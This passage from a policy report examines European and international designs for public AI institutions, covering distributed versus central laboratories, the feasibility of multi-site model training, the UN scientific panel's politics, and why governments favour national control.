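CERN itself later supported a distributed approach. *A European Strategy for AI in science* (2025), by CERN and three other European research organisations (EMBL, ESO and ILL), responded to the Commission's plans for an AI research programme called RAISE. It proposed a central council and a small number of linked centres of excellence. The centres would use large public computing facilities and set aside time for scientists.

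Some of these supporters would benefit from the design they recommend. Koski's organisation already ran a large computing centre, and the four research organisations suggested that bodies like themselves could host some of the new centres. They are also among the people who know most about running shared facilities, so their interest is a reason to check their cost claims rather than dismiss them. The advisers' proposal included no budget to check them against.

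### The case for one hub and a few large sites

Holger Hoos, a founder of CLAIRE, a European network of AI laboratories, wanted a new central facility with supercomputers reserved for AI researchers. He told Science|Business that any hugely ambitious project "needs a visible focal point", and feared that governments could create EDIRAS by renaming old programmes. Grobert replied that EDIRAS would include existing facilities but also require heavy investment in new ones.

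Hoos's fear is plausible because a government can join a network without spending much, for example by relabelling a building it already owns. A central laboratory makes this harder, since everyone can see whether the building and the computers exist. CLAIRE and another association, euRobotics, asked for €100 billion over six years, or €16.7 billion a year. That is well above the €10.5 billion a year in the Centre for Future Generations plan, which would put researchers in one city and computers at one to five sites.

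Some evidence also favors putting researchers in one place, since remote teams produced fewer breakthroughs in the study of 20 million research articles described earlier. A laboratory that hopes to invent new methods for AI safety has more reason to gather its researchers than one that helps biologists use existing tools.

Large computing sites have the advantage of flexibility, because researchers can easily divide a big cluster among hundreds of small experiments but would struggle to combine hundreds of small clusters for one big experiment. According to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Atlanta could complete 23 training runs a month on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. A public laboratory with such a site could spend one month on small experiments and the next on a single large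 model.

But choosing a hub takes time. A Commission source told Science|Business that EU governments would struggle to agree on one location because AI is such a sensitive subject. Grobert thought a single site was outdated anyway, now that people work from home. Although that is a good argument about routine work, it is weak for secret work because nobody should inspect a dangerous model's weights at home.

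The two sides disagree more about people than about computers. Researchers could work at many universities, use three or four large computing clusters, and gather at a modest hub for a few months at a time. This design would resemble CERN more than a single AI campus or a loose network of small computing centres would.

### Can distant data centres train one model?

Suppose five data centres train a model together in the usual way. Each starts with a full copy of the weights. A program splits a batch of text into five parts, and each site calculates how to adjust the weights to predict its part better. The sites exchange these adjustments, average them and all apply the result, which keeps their copies identical. Every site has to wait for the slowest one and for the network before it can start the next batch.

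A single model can be trained across distant sites if the links between them are good enough. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical training run at 23 American sites along 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. The model has 72 trillion weights, and the sites exchange corrections about every five seconds for 100 days. Distance is a small problem, because a signal covers the whole route in only 24 milliseconds. The amount of data is a much larger problem, because neighbouring sites need a connection of 6 petabits (750,000 gigabytes) per second, nearly 3,000 times the 260 gigabytes per second that CERN reports for its entire grid.

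Even so, the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the price of building the data centres, and would add at most five days to training. Nobody has built this network, but companies have tried the method on a smaller scale. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby data centre buildings. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion weights at two sites about 1,000 kilometres apart and kept over 96% of the speed of a single site, according to AIgazine's *Decentralized AI training*.

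#### Exchanging results less often

Researchers can use much cheaper connections if the sites communicate less. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model on its own data for perhaps 100 steps, then calculates how the weights have changed. A coordinating program averages the changes from all the sites, updates the shared model and sends it back. The sites communicate about a hundredth as often as in ordinary training.

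The copies drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them wastes some of the work. Epoch AI estimated that using eight sites instead of one is like cutting the computing power by a factor of 1.5, so the eight sites do the useful work of about five. The loss grows with the number of sites and could reach a factor of six with 10,000 sites.

Computers also lose working time while they wait for data. For INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights that the company Prime Intellect trained over the internet, the computers worked separately for about 38 minutes and then spent 7 minutes exchanging results, so communication took nearly a sixth of the time.

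Google's researchers removed most of this waiting in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). They divided the model into 24 pieces and sent one piece at a time while training continued. The coordinating program can proceed with results from a single site, but it waits briefly for others when there is time. It gives more weight to sites that have processed more text. If a site breaks down, the others keep training, and the broken site catches up later.

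The researchers simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, so that one fails roughly every 26 seconds. Eight separate groups of chips still spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for a system that kept all its chips in step. Models of up to 9 billion weights trained with this method scored about as well as ordinarily trained models. In another test, the method worked with two generations of chips that ran at different speeds, which would help an institute whose members buy their machines in different years.

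| Trial or estimate | Sites | Model size, in weights | Cost of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's test | 2 | 340 billion | Less than 4% of speed |
| Google's test across American regions | 4 | 12 billion | No clear loss of quality |
| Epoch AI's estimate for DiLoCo | 8 | Not specified | Like losing a third of the computing power |
| Epoch AI's imaginary network | 23 | 72 trillion | At most 5% more time |

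Google's test across American regions used ordinary connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

Google's good results may be compatible with the estimated loss of a third. The newer method is probably better. Test scores are also a rough measure, and a model with a third less training may score only slightly worse. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) still treats the loss of quality from combining separate copies of a model as a problem to solve.

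#### What this means for a public laboratory

These methods would reduce the delay caused by dividing computing power among sites in several countries. As calculated earlier, the 400,000 chips in the European plan could finish a frontier-scale run in 29 days as one machine, while one of five sites would need nearly five months alone. If the five sites worked together over very fast links that added 5% to the time, they would need about 30 days. If they exchanged data only occasionally, with the loss estimated for eight sites, they would need about 44 days. The 44-day estimate is less certain because the published tests of occasional exchange used much smaller models.

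Companies still have reasons to prefer a single campus. Epoch AI notes that using several sites adds points of failure, makes the engineering harder and requires separate permits for each place. A European laboratory with sites in several countries would also face different national rules. It would have to guard a full copy of the model at every site, so each added site would be another place from which the model could be stolen.

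Some newer kinds of training are easier to spread across many sites. When a model learns by attempting tasks, many computers can produce attempts separately, even if their copies of the model are a few training steps out of date. Another site then uses the scored attempts to adjust the weights. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way, using more than 800 machines.

A network of small university computers is a much less promising way to train a frontier model. According to Epoch AI, the largest training runs conducted over the internet in December 2025 used about a thousandth as much computing as the largest frontier runs. The biggest active network would have needed about 35 years to complete a run of 10²⁷ operations. Training over the internet was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training, but Epoch AI did not expect it to catch up this decade.

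### What can a panel see from outside?

An assessment panel avoids nearly all of this, because its members can read a paper from Nairobi as easily as one from California. But if researchers at companies produce the best evidence and don't publish it, a more international panel will not find it.

Insisting on peer-reviewed research is good scientific practice, but the Carnegie Endowment (2024) pointed out that it excludes the newest information, which companies hold. Including more countries and subjects also makes a panel slower and its report less focused. Carnegie proposed several assessments with different strengths, since no single one could meet all these needs.

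The climate panel could work slowly because the climate changes much more slowly than AI. It first reported "a discernible human influence on global climate" seven years after its founding, according to *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks*. The United Nations panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would increase three- to eightfold in the year between two annual reports.

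The panel's figures were out of date when they appeared. It published the 75% figure for American computing power in July 2026, 16 months after the data behind it ended. If the performance of leading systems kept doubling every nine months, it more than tripled in that time. The panel can update narrow subjects in its thematic briefs and concentrate on questions whose answers change more slowly, such as whether anyone has a reliable way to control AI agents.

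### The objection to an "IPCC for AI"

Some critics think a panel would do harm even if it were quick. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, made this case after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*. The paper repeats complaints that the climate panel stresses risks over good news, pushes scientists towards a consensus, and lets governments fill its author teams with people who share their politics. It also warns that an AI panel could gain a role in approving new models before companies release them.

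A second article, the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Why creating an international body for AI is a bad idea*, argues that markets would handle AI better than government planners would. The version on Fox News adds that political representatives help write the climate panel's final reports and that the panel's summaries sensationalise the science.

The best reply is that an AI panel need not copy those parts of the climate panel. In *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now heads Microsoft's AI business, proposed a body run by computer scientists, with no political appointees and no policy proposals. He argued that it would be cheap and would give companies a trusted place to report what they know.

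The UN panel follows much of this advice. Governments appoint its members but cannot approve or change its text, and it has no power to license a model. These limits address most of the complaint about politics. There is less evidence so far that companies would confide in a panel, since developers still choose most of the test results that governments see.

The United Nations panel's first report also gives some evidence against the charge of one-sided pessimism. On jobs, it cites an American study that found a relative fall of about 15% in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. It also cites Danish research that found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages, and concludes that the evidence does not settle the question. A reader who saw only one of these studies would be much more confident about the effect on jobs.

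The complaint about consensus is harder to answer, since the UN panel's members probably left some disputed material out of their report. Without a panel, though, governments would rely more on company reports and whichever experts they happened to know, who may have their own prejudices. The UN panel could reduce the problem by adding a few pages to its report on the main claims its members disputed and the arguments on each side.

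## Which designs have governments adopted, and why?

By early December 2026, governments had set up assessment panels and testing institutes, and the European Union was paying for computers that researchers at many sites share. Seven EU countries had also announced a central laboratory, the European Future AI Lab, which should open in the second quarter of 2027. Its starting budget is a little over €1 billion, about a thirtieth of the estimated cost of a laboratory that trains frontier models. Governments' wish to keep control of technology at home explains these choices better than price or speed does.

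### What is running, planned or proposed

| Body | Stage and date | Members | Job | Money | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Running since November 2023 | Britain | Tests models | £60 million planned for 2026/27 | Government office with no power to demand models |
| International AI Safety Report | Second edition, February 2026 | Over 30 countries and organisations nominate advisers | Assesses research | Britain funds it | Agreement at the 2023 summit |
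| International Computation and AI Network | Launched January 2024 | Swiss foreign ministry, universities and foreign partners | Shares compute and expertise | Mostly in-kind | Voluntary partnership |
| NAAIMES, the network of testing institutes | Running since November 2024 | Nine countries and the EU | Shares testing methods | Members pay their own staff | Voluntary agreement |
| UN scientific panel | Created August 2025, members appointed February 2026 | 40 experts | Assesses research | Existing UN resources and donations | General Assembly resolution 79/325 |
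| AI Factories | 19 sites chosen by October 2025 | EU and participating countries | Offer compute and technical help | Over €2.6 billion, including smaller linked centres | EU supercomputing regulation |
| RAISE | Pilot launched November 2025 | EU | Distributed institute for AI in science | €107 million for the pilot, plus €675 million for compute and training | EU research programme |
| European Future AI Lab | Announced December 2026, opening planned for April–June 2027 | Seven EU countries, the European Commission and companies | Central laboratory | Over €1 billion | EU consortium, awaiting approval |
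| AI gigafactories | Bids due November 2026 | EU and 18 of its countries | Large computing sites | €10 billion public and €20 billion private, mostly still to be committed | EU supercomputing regulation, as amended |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Proposed by China, July 2025 | Open to other countries | Cooperation on technology and rules | No sum in the proposal | Would need a founding agreement |
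| CERN for AI, as costed in 2024 | Proposal | EU and close partners | Trains frontier models | €31.5 billion needed over three years | Would be an EU joint undertaking |

None of the bodies in the table is a central laboratory that every country may join. The founders of the European body are all EU members.

### The European Future AI Lab

Heads of government and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris on 2 December 2026. Its founding countries are Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland. According to the French president's office (Élysée, *Europe Launches EFAI*, 2026), EFAI will build a non-profit laboratory that practises open science. The founders intend it for research that pays off too slowly for venture capital but needs more computing power and engineers than a university can supply.

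The laboratory will work on frontier models and should start in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. The official announcement puts more emphasis on going beyond large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots. Both could be right if EFAI looks for new methods through fairly small experiments rather than trying to train a rival to the best chatbots. Its planned computing power also suggests this approach.

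The cash comes largely from companies. Private partners have pledged €800 million over five years. They include AMD, an American chip designer, and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns Lidl supermarkets. If this pledge is part of the initial €1 billion, companies are providing up to four-fifths of it.

The governments' largest contribution will probably be in kind. They plan to give EFAI 100 million hours a year on AI chips in public facilities, also for five years. That is equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously.

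### How far would the money go?

EFAI's cash budget of €1 billion over five years averages €200 million a year. That is about 2% of the roughly €10.5 billion a year that the 2024 plan for a frontier laboratory would spend over its first three years. The laboratory is usually estimated to cost €30 billion to €35 billion.

The comparison slightly understates EFAI's resources, because the 2024 plan includes the cost of chips and EFAI will borrow them. At an assumed price of €2 per chip-hour, the governments' computing time is worth another €200 million a year. Cash and computing time would total €400 million a year, or about 4% of the larger plan.

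That is close to the €370 million a year estimated earlier for a safety laboratory with 500 staff. EFAI might employ fewer people. If it spent three-quarters of its cash on staff, at the €500,000 per person assumed in the 2024 plan, it could afford 300 people.

At the rates used earlier, training a small model with 8 billion weights from scratch takes about 14,000 chip-hours, so EFAI could do this roughly 7,000 times a year. A frontier-scale run would take about 278 million chip-hours. That is almost three years of EFAI's entire allowance, and unused computing time can't be carried over. Its researchers will be able to try many ideas but will need someone else's computers to find out whether the best ones work at full scale.

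### Who will control it?

EFAI's founders have chosen a legal form called a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC). At least three EU countries have to apply to create one, and the Commission then sets it up by a formal decision. Other EU countries can join later. A paper by the Council of the EU lists a consortium for language technologies among the existing EDICs, so EFAI's lawyers have a model to follow.

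Companies can join an EDIC too, but member countries must together hold a majority of the votes, however much the companies pay. This partly protects EFAI from its donors. They still have influence, because a laboratory that gets most of its cash from companies has to consider whether they will renew their pledges after five years.

AMD's position is the most awkward. DW, a German broadcaster, reports that the company has also signed a letter of intent to supply chips for the EU's planned gigafactories. If EFAI's researchers wrote their software for AMD's chips, other European laboratories would have more reason to buy those chips. That might also benefit Europe by weakening NVIDIA's dominance, but AMD should have no part in EFAI's choice of chips.

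EFAI's advisory committee includes Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish research institute IDEAS, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026). He also sits on the UN panel, which may one day have to assess EFAI's research.

### RAISE and the AI Factories

The EU adopted the distributed design before it announced a laboratory. In November 2025, the Commission launched a pilot of RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, at a summit in Copenhagen. *EU launches €107M RAISE virtual institute to accelerate AI-driven science* (Gülen, 2025) reported that the pilot would receive €107 million from Horizon Europe. The package also included €600 million for access to computers and €75 million for training AI researchers.

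RAISE is a "virtual institute", so its researchers stay where they are. It resembles EDIRAS, the distributed institute the Commission's scientific advisers proposed the year before. At €2 per chip-hour, €600 million buys 300 million chip-hours for scientists in every field across the EU. The seven governments plan to lend EFAI 500 million chip-hours over five years.

The larger problem is timing, because the €600 million is supposed to pay for computing time at gigafactories that companies could still bid to build until November 2026. Until these open, scientists depend mostly on the AI Factories, which are public supercomputing centres with staff who help researchers and companies use the machines. EuroHPC JU, the EU's supercomputing body, chose six more in October 2025, in Czechia, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania and Spain, bringing the total to 19 (EuroHPC JU, 2025).

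A country without an AI Factory can set up an "antenna", a smaller centre that gives the country's researchers secure remote access to a computer elsewhere. The EU and participating countries have committed over €2.6 billion to the factories and antennas, according to the news site EU Reporter. This is more than twice EFAI's initial funding, so in Europe, at least, governments have committed more money to the distributed design than to a central laboratory.

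### The gigafactories

An AI gigafactory would be a much larger computing site. In July 2026, the EU opened bidding for up to seven of them, with a total investment target of €30 billion. According to The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories*, the EU and national governments would provide up to €10 billion, which they hope will attract at least €20 billion from private investors.

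If all seven gigafactories go ahead, they will cost an average of €4.3 billion each. Governments are paying much less at the start. Balkan Green Energy News' *EU opens AI Gigafactories call to spur over EUR 30 billion* reports that the first group will include up to four projects. Each can get at most €100 million from the EU in its first phase, and the participating countries have to match that amount. The public money mainly buys computing time, so companies will run the gigafactories and governments will be large customers.

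Eighteen EU countries are taking part, including France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain. Luxembourg and the Netherlands, which helped to found EFAI, are not on the list. Agence Europe reports that Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain are backing projects in which each site must have at least 100,000 high-performance processors by the end of its second phase. If these processors match the chips assumed earlier, one site could finish a frontier-scale training run in under four months.

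So Europe may get computers large enough to train frontier models, but in facilities that EFAI does not control. The European Commission calls the gigafactories "private-led" and wants companies, researchers and public bodies to share them. A commercial customer that pays for a year in advance could easily get priority over a public research project.

Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, reported that governments had committed only about €1 billion to the plan when bidding opened, and that the chips would still be American. According to The Decoder, the big American technology companies spend about 20 times the full €30 billion.

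### Is any of this a CERN for AI?

Von der Leyen said in February 2025 that she had "launched the idea of a CERN of AI", and the Commission later compared the gigafactories to CERN. Hoos and Irgens, who lead the European AI laboratory network CAIRNE (formerly CLAIRE), reject the comparison and accuse the Commission of playing with words.

CERN's success has been attributed to six features: a founding treaty, independence secured by purely public money, a council of scientists and officials, funding that lasts for decades, a single site, and visiting researchers who take home what they learn.

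The gigafactories fail most of these tests. They have no treaty, no council of scientists and no research programme of their own. Companies will lead them, and they will be spread over as many as seven sites. RAISE has a scientific purpose and public money, but it has no central site and depends on the Commission's research budget.

EFAI comes closer because it will have its own researchers and the support of several governments. But it relies on private money, its pledges last five years, and its founders chose an EU consortium over a treaty.

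Whether that matters depends on the feature. A treaty would give EFAI more security, but ITER's treaty has not prevented a cash shortfall. Private money is a bigger worry if EFAI studies the dangers of its donors' products than if it looks for more efficient ways to train models. The short funding period seems the most serious weakness. The founders say they want research that takes too long for venture capital, and a venture capital fund typically lasts about ten years.

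Hoos and Irgens are right about the label, because a government that buys time on a company's computer has not founded a laboratory. They do have a stake in the answer, since their members would be natural candidates to work in a new European centre.

### The Swiss network and the Chinese proposal

Switzerland is one of two other governments that have tried to reach beyond Europe and the United States. Its foreign ministry launched the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN) with the country's two federal technical universities at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024. ICAIN's partners include Data Science Africa, which trains researchers across Africa, and the organisation behind Finland's LUMI supercomputer.

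ICAIN aims to give researchers in poorer countries computing power and expert help for projects on problems such as farming and health. Its distributed design is cheap because the partners already own the computers. However, the partners' own researchers want to use the same machines, so a scientist in Nairobi may get a few weeks on a Swiss supercomputer but can't rely on it for a five-year project.

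China's proposal is more political. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang called for a World AI Cooperation Organization, and China suggested putting its headquarters in the city. The organisation would help countries, especially developing ones, share technology and align their rules and technical standards. Li warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies.

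The body China described in 2025 would be a forum for cooperation, with no laboratory of its own. It would overlap with the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which China also supports. It would appeal to developing countries by offering practical help that the UN panel has no money to provide. The risk is that, with its headquarters in Shanghai, it would promote Chinese standards and products, much as an American-led body would promote American ones.

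### How the UN panel lost its consensus

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution creating its AI panel on 26 August 2025 without a vote, as no country objected strongly enough to request one. In February 2026, the United States requested a vote on the appointment of the panel's 40 members. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Only the United States and Paraguay voted no. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 UN members did not vote.

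Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact* reports that Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the American mission, objected to the panel as "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the United States would not give up authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained that the UN had not chosen the panel's members transparently. The United States would prefer to work with countries that share its values.

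She told the UN to return to its core missions, such as peace and humanitarian aid, and to stop trying to regulate technologies that will determine which countries lead economically and strategically, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026).

The complaint about overreach is weak because the panel can neither regulate AI nor recommend policies. Its description of the risks can still shape the rules that governments write later, and the United States may fear this influence. But the same objection would apply to any widely read scientific report.

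The worry about authoritarian influence is better supported. The panel has two members from China and one from Russia, and governments nominated some of the candidates. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it suspected the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, of a conflict of interest. Still, three people out of 40 can't control a text that all the members review, and no government can edit it.

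The American criticism about transparency had some merit. Guterres replied that three UN bodies had independently reviewed the 2,600 candidates, but this doesn't explain why some experts were chosen over others. Ukraine abstained even though it objected to only one name, which suggests that governments had to accept or reject the whole list.

Supporters mostly argued that countries needed the panel. Guterres said the panel would let all countries discuss AI "on an equal footing", whatever their technical capacity. Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries' bloc, wanted a guarantee that those countries would help shape AI's future. Spain argued that no state can build the necessary rules alone. Britain supported the panel but warned that governments would use its reports only if they trusted its independence.

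These arguments are strongest for countries that have no testing institute and no AI companies to question. The United States has both, so it gains less from a panel.

American opposition did not stop the panel, because the panel needed almost nothing from the American government. Countries have no veto in the General Assembly, two American professors serve as members in a personal capacity, and anyone can read published research. A central laboratory would have been much more vulnerable to that opposition, because it would depend on American chips and often on American companies' consent.

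### Is price the reason?

Cost is the most obvious explanation for why governments have founded panels but not frontier laboratories. A panel costs a few million a year, while even a rich country would hesitate to pay a share of the €31.5 billion for a laboratory.

But the EU is willing to plan for sums of that size. In late November 2026 it was planning to invest €50 billion in AI and quantum computing, in addition to the gigafactories, according to CNA's *EU plans 50 billion euro investment in AI, quantum computing* (2026). Price therefore cannot be the only consideration. Both programmes are still plans, though, and spending on this scale is easier to announce than to fund.

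The UN panel's finances also count against this explanation. Governments could have paid for the panel from the UN's regular budget at a trivial cost to each of them, but they chose to rely on borrowed staff and donations. They are reluctant to pay for shared institutions even when the price is far below €31.5 billion. Price probably explains why EFAI is small, but it doesn't explain why governments will spend more on computers in their own countries than on a shared laboratory.

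### Is it speed?

The UN panel published its first report ten months after the General Assembly created it. The gigafactories have been much slower. The Commission announced them in February 2025, and companies' bids were due 21 months later, on 12 November 2026.

Changing the law took part of that time. EU ministers approved new rules for the supercomputing body on 9 December 2025, according to *Outcomes of the EU Competitiveness Council in December*, a bulletin from CZELO, the Czech research office in Brussels. The EU had adopted the old regulation in 2021, before AI became, in the words of a Council of the EU document, a "highly competitive domain globally".

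EFAI is a useful test of how quickly a central laboratory can open. If it keeps to its schedule, it will open four to seven months after it was announced, which is faster than the UN panel. This may be feasible because EFAI will use existing public computers and an existing legal form, and will begin with seven countries. Officials must have prepared it for some time before the announcement, so the full interval is longer.

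How quickly governments can start a panel or a laboratory therefore depends more on how much they have to build first than on which of the two they choose. CERN's founders signed their convention in July 1953 and it took effect in September 1954, so even a treaty need not take many years. Buildings, power supplies and tens of thousands of chips take longer to put in place, but governments can avoid that delay by borrowing existing ones. EFAI's schedule is still only a plan, and the Commission has not yet approved its consortium.

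### Is it rivalry between the United States and China?

Rivalry between the United States and China explains which countries are missing from these bodies. China is not in the network of testing institutes, the United States voted against appointing the UN panel's members, and neither country is a founder of EFAI. A frontier laboratory with both as members would have to decide which of them could see its best models.

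Rivalry between the two countries doesn't fully explain the change in the American position. They were already rivals in August 2025, when both let the UN resolution pass, and the same American president was in office then. The most likely additional cause is that the panel had since gained named members and a first report to write, but the Trump administration's growing hostility to UN work on AI may also have played a part.

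ITER is a stronger counterexample to the idea that rivalry prevents shared laboratories. China, Russia and the United States have stayed in it for almost 20 years, through trade disputes and a war in Europe. Fusion power has not yet made money or given any country a military advantage, so the partners give up little by sharing their research. AI already does both. Rivalry prevents a shared laboratory when the members expect to use its results against each other soon.

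### Is it national control?

The desire for national control is the explanation that best fits the record. Governments have agreed most easily to designs that don't limit what they do with their own technology. The UN panel has no powers, the testing institutes keep their own staff and secrets, and the AI Factories are in the countries that help pay for them.

France shows how strongly a government can prefer a site at home. When the gigafactory bidding opened, it promised to order €100 million of computing capacity for French public bodies, including hospitals and research organisations, but only from a project on French soil. A project in Spain would presumably not have qualified for this order, even with a better site.

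European leaders also give control as their reason. At the Paris conference where EFAI began, von der Leyen said that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. She wanted Europe to invest where its dependence was most dangerous. Lovelace's refusal to give up authority over AI comes from the same desire for control, in a country with more to lose by sharing.

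EFAI is a partial exception, since seven governments will share one laboratory. But they are lending it time on computers they still control, and any of them could withdraw that time more easily than money already paid into a common fund. EFAI also plans to publish its science, which American and Chinese companies can then use. Europe would keep the trained researchers, the start-ups they create and the ability to do the work again.

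Europe's control over its gigafactories also has limits that money can't quickly remove. The three companies that have offered chips for them, AMD, NVIDIA and Qualcomm, are all American. If the United States banned exports, the European sites could keep using the machines they had but couldn't replace them with equally good ones. The Commission hopes that steady orders from the gigafactories will eventually support European AI chips, but a new chip takes years to design, and the most advanced chip factories are mostly in Taiwan.
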